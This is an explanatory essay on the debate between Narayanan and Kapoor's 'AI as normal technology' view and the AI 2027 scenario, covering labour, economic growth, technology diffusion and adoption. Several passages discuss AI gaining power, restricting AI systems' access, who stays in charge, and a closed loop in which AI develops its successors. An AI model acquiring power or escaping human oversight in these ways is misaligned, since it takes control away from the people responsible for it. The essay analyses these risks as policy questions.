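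Windows on Theory, a computer science blog, distinguishes systems with short-term goals, such as a program that completes code, from systems that plan their own long-term strategies. People can use any number of short-term systems, so they would have help in a contest with a long-term one, unlike a chess player, who competes unaided.

Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) instead calls AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's effects on society are unpredictable, but think the same was true of cars and social media. Their comparison only partly answers this claim. Cars changed cities in ways nobody expected, but the car itself did roughly what its designers intended, and the developers of language models often can't say the same of their models.

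### Horses and tractors

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production in the same way that horses had lost theirs in farming. The steam engine had not reduced the number of horses, which grew for decades as railways brought more goods to carry to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States then fell from more than 21 million in 1900 to about 3 million in 1960. Someone looking at the historical record in 1900 would have had little reason to expect this decline.

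When machines took over physical work, people moved to work that needed thought. Leontief's comparison suggests that if machines take over that work as well, people will have no other kind of work to move to.

The usual objection is *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 contracts or 10 lesson plans, and a person can write 1 contract or 2 lesson plans. For each lesson plan written, the machine gives up two contracts, but the person gives up only half a contract. If machine time is scarce, the machine should write the contracts and people should write the lesson plans.

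This guarantees that people have something to sell but not what price they will get, because nobody will pay a person more for a lesson plan than a machine-made one costs.

| Price of an hour of machine time | Machine's cost per lesson plan | Most a person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $40 |
| $10 | $1 | $2 |
| $1 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

The person has the same comparative advantage in every row. Economists who rely on the principle, such as Noah Smith, therefore stress that computing power will stay scarce. An hourly wage of 20 cents also buys more than it seems to, because lesson plans have become cheap too and an hour's work still buys two of them. But food and rent may not have become cheaper, particularly if data centres compete for the same land and electricity. Horses had this problem when their work stopped covering the cost of their feed, even though they never lost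 their comparative advantage.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can own shares in machines or vote to tax them. That might keep people out of poverty, but it wouldn't make their labour necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor think human labour will stay necessary. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, because most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution and today's factory workers mainly supervise machines. They also quote the sociologist Karen Levy on the work truck drivers do beyond the motorway driving that a truck could do itself. Drivers inspect their vehicles, secure the load, make repairs, deal with customers and may wait hours for a loading bay.

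### When machines do the research

The argument about growth starts from how economists usually describe the production of ideas:

$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{S}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes the economy, and Δ*A*/*A* is its growth rate. *S* is research effort, in suitable units, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. If β is 3, research effort has to rise by about 3 per cent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 per cent a year. Rich countries have managed something like this by training a growing share of their people as researchers, but they can't do so for ever because the share can't exceed 100 per cent.

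If machines supply the researchers, *S* no longer depends on the number of people. Better ideas make the economy more productive, so it can build more machines, which produce more ideas. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in ideas lets the economy build 4 per cent more artificial researchers. Growth then speeds up, because only 3 per cent more are needed to keep it steady. If the gain adds only 2 per cent more, growth slows. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold works in much the same way, except that their feedback runs through AI companies' algorithms rather than the whole economy.

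Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied such models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In some versions, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite at a definite date. They also showed that a single task can prevent this if its productivity doesn't improve. Suppose every household wants one hour of care with each box of manufactured goods, and 100 workers can each provide one hour of care or make one box in a given time. Factory work then becomes more productive, while care work does not.

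| Boxes per factory worker | Workers in factories | Workers in care | Boxes with an hour of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

Factories have become a thousand times more productive, and the economy has not quite doubled. Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Large productivity gains made farming a small part of the economy, and overall growth came to depend on other sectors. Research also has equivalents of care, such as clinical trials.

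The example assumes that households won't accept extra boxes instead of care. If they would, output could rise much further, and if machines could provide care, this limit on output would disappear. The care workers also do well, since everyone needs what they provide, so the task that limits growth also keeps people employed. It would therefore be hard for explosive growth to arrive while people still had plenty of essential work, or for all essential work to disappear without growth speeding up.

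### Capability, power and people with tools

These arguments all start from what AI systems can do, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is the wrong place to start. By calling AI a "normal" technology, they mean that people should expect it to affect society in the way other powerful technologies have, through many slow steps that people can influence. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels fairly abnormal. A guide on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, concedes that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

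Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that intelligence matters less than *power*, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. A very capable AI would likewise be dangerous only if it gained power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly assume it would, and try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power.

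Capability is a means of getting power, although the two are different, since a brilliant prisoner may have a lot of capability and little power. A system that is good at persuasion, planning and breaking into computers depends less on people to grant it power, so restricting its access works less well.

Their second claim, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, is that AI should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. This is close to true by definition, since those people can always copy the AI's answers.

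*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mocks the point. It borrows from a joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. In the joke, a person standing on a train is larger than the train. This is a fair response as far as size goes, but people want to know whether the person is driving the train. A manager who approves everything an AI proposes is part of a very capable team but adds nothing to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison is the right one for working out how much a society with AI can achieve, but it doesn't settle who would be in charge.

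### Why good technology spreads slowly

Their third claim is that a technology changes the economy only after several stages, each with its own speed limit. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the language model, and *innovation* turns the method into useful products. Individuals and firms then *adopt* the products. Use spreads more widely through *diffusion*, which may require new laws, habits and kinds of organisation. Rapid invention doesn't make diffusion rapid. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost, although better technology exists.

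Safety is one reason for the delay. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody can know before the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or fate, in areas such as crime and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

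Another reason is that some lessons come only from use. A game-playing program can practise against itself for millions of games in a few hours, but developers of self-driving cars had to release them gradually, improving them before each expansion, which took more than two decades. Organisations also depend on unwritten knowledge, which an AI system may have to learn separately in each one.

The main historical precedent is electricity. By the early 1880s there were light bulbs, and New York and London had generating stations. The economic historian David (1990) found that electric motors provided only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and took roughly another two decades to reach 50 per cent.

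Slate's *The Shock of the New* (2007) describes how a steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which turned belts on several floors. Machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine, whatever the order of the work. When owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, they kept the belts, the floors and the awkward layout, and productivity barely improved. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of production. This required new buildings, so owners with serviceable old ones had good reason to wait. It also required training workers differently and giving them more freedom to act on their own.

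David attributed about half of the sharp acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the eventual spread of these smaller motors. He was writing about computers as much as electricity. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, productivity in the 1980s grew at its slowest rate for decades, and the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David thought it was too early for the gains from computers to show, and American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s.

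One precedent can't show how long AI will take to spread, since an office doesn't need a new building to start using a chatbot. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the more basic objection that a technology can arrive gradually without being continuous with earlier ones. This is right, because a technology could take 40 years to spread and still leave people without work, as the tractor left horses.

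### The exchange with the authors of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, members of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far exceed human ability. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked for AI use in the most cautious settings. Hospitals have no good sepsis predictor, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In other surveys, AI use among lawyers rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, and 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. People could start without a contract, a training course or even their employer's permission. An AI system that works somewhat like a human assistant fits into an existing office far more easily than an electric motor did into a steam-powered factory.

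These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much difference it makes. The group's other reply is stronger. In its scenario, AI needs to spread through only a few organisations, chiefly the AI companies, which are lightly regulated and already use it eagerly. If their systems became superintelligent, those systems could help remove the obstacles to adoption everywhere else. On self-driving cars, the group notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the two decades reflect how slowly machines learn today, not a permanent limit.

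Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that the reply mostly didn't address their position. They expect AI to improve human ability too, and don't claim that human ability is fixed by biology. Their view doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. They doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems and improving a system's design wouldn't remove them. But they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if machines do achieve it.

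In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, at lower cost. Until then, a person who loses a task to a machine can probably switch to another. A strong AGI would by definition also be better than people at switching to new tasks. Both sides agreed that the result would not be normal at all if somebody built and deployed one within a decade.

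This concession narrows the dispute a great deal. Both sides accept, in effect, that people could end up like Leontief's horses, but they disagree about whether and when anyone will build AI that replaces people as the tractor replaced horses. Three *AI 2027* contributors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think no company can produce strong AGI in the laboratory because such a system would need long experience of the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both sides also agree that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons and government decisions.

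### A billion dollars' worth of thinking for a thousand

Genewein and colleagues describe a possibility between these positions, which they call *cognitive industrialization*. It requires no machine more capable than today's. They estimate that the computing cost of a given piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost, after *n* years,

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{4^n}$$

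| Years from now | Cost if it falls fourfold a year | Cost if it falls twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 6 | $244,000 | $15.6 million |
| 8 | $15,300 | $3.9 million |
| 10 | $954 | $977,000 |

The fourfold figure combines hardware that gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year with algorithms that need a third as much computing for the same work. Together these give a 4.5-fold improvement, rounded down to four. The prices developers charge for a fixed level of performance have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of five to ten a year in one study and thirteen in another, though competition explains part of this. The calculation depends on both trends lasting another decade and the work staying the same. It does not cover the cost of the most capable system of 2036, which could be as high as ever.

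If they are right, almost anyone could afford the kind of computation that now produces a batch of mathematical manuscripts or finds hundreds of security flaws. This kind of thinking would become a commodity, as mechanical power did. Genewein and colleagues mention several possible obstacles. Useful work might require ever larger models, developers might use the extra computing power for their own research, and both sides in contests such as cyber-defence might spend more. Tasks that still need people would also become bottlenecks.

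Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible can accept all of this, and Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the mechanisation of physical work. But their analysis suggests that price is often not the obstacle. Making Epic's sepsis tool free, for example, would not have improved it. Cheap computing should make the most difference to mental work that people now leave undone because it would cost too much, such as checking every line of an old program for mistakes.

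### What the adoption figures show so far

Adoption figures can support either side. A survey cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent after three years. But PCs were expensive, while chatbots can be free, and most people used AI so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

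Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that this raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. Those figures are exactly a quarter of the shares of working hours spent using AI, so the calculation assumes that AI makes an hour's work about 25 per cent more productive. Nobody measured the gain in the economy as a whole. A year later, they estimated that about 55 per cent of adults used AI and that it was used in 5.7 per cent of working hours. AI spread much faster than electric motors did, but it still accounted for a small share of working hours.

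Software is the best place to look for what comes next, because it is further along. Narayanan wrote in 2026 that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. This has neither caused an explosion of new software nor made engineers obsolete, though people had hoped or feared a year earlier that it would do both. Teams release software somewhat faster, but it remains unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in AI research, even if machines come to lead all the tasks in it, because people would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify. He also doubts that more output means more progress. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and researchers who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

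The software evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor for now, but it is weak evidence against the other side, who also expect modest effects until machines take over the last parts of the process. Some developments that look important, such as the test scores of late 2026, fit both views. In the joint statement, both sides expected AI to master most existing tests within a few years, possibly including ARC-AGI-3.

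| What to watch | Narayanan and Kapoor expect | The *AI 2027* authors expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, once machines do nearly every task in it | Modest acceleration, with people still a bottleneck | Dramatic acceleration |
| Simple errands, such as booking a flight | Unreliable for much longer than ten years | Reliable within five to ten years |
| Use in hospitals, courts and other high-risk settings | Decades of slow change | Fast informal use that bypasses institutions |
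| Jobs in which people outperform AI | Many, for at least 50 years | Virtually none after strong AGI |

Testing AI on everyday errands may be the quickest way to learn whether it differs in kind from earlier technologies. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People will disagree about whether any product qualifies, but users can check whether it completed a specific task correctly, such as booking a flight.

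The first row matters most, and outsiders can't observe it without the companies' help. Anthropic's chart of its own research shows Claude leading about a quarter of the work, but still shows 0 per cent at the next level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on individual tasks. Narayanan thinks people can stay in control at that level too, if they still check the overall process at enough points. He is more worried about a closed loop in which AI develops its successors without people, and thinks regulating that loop would be better than limiting computing power or banning "superintelligence".
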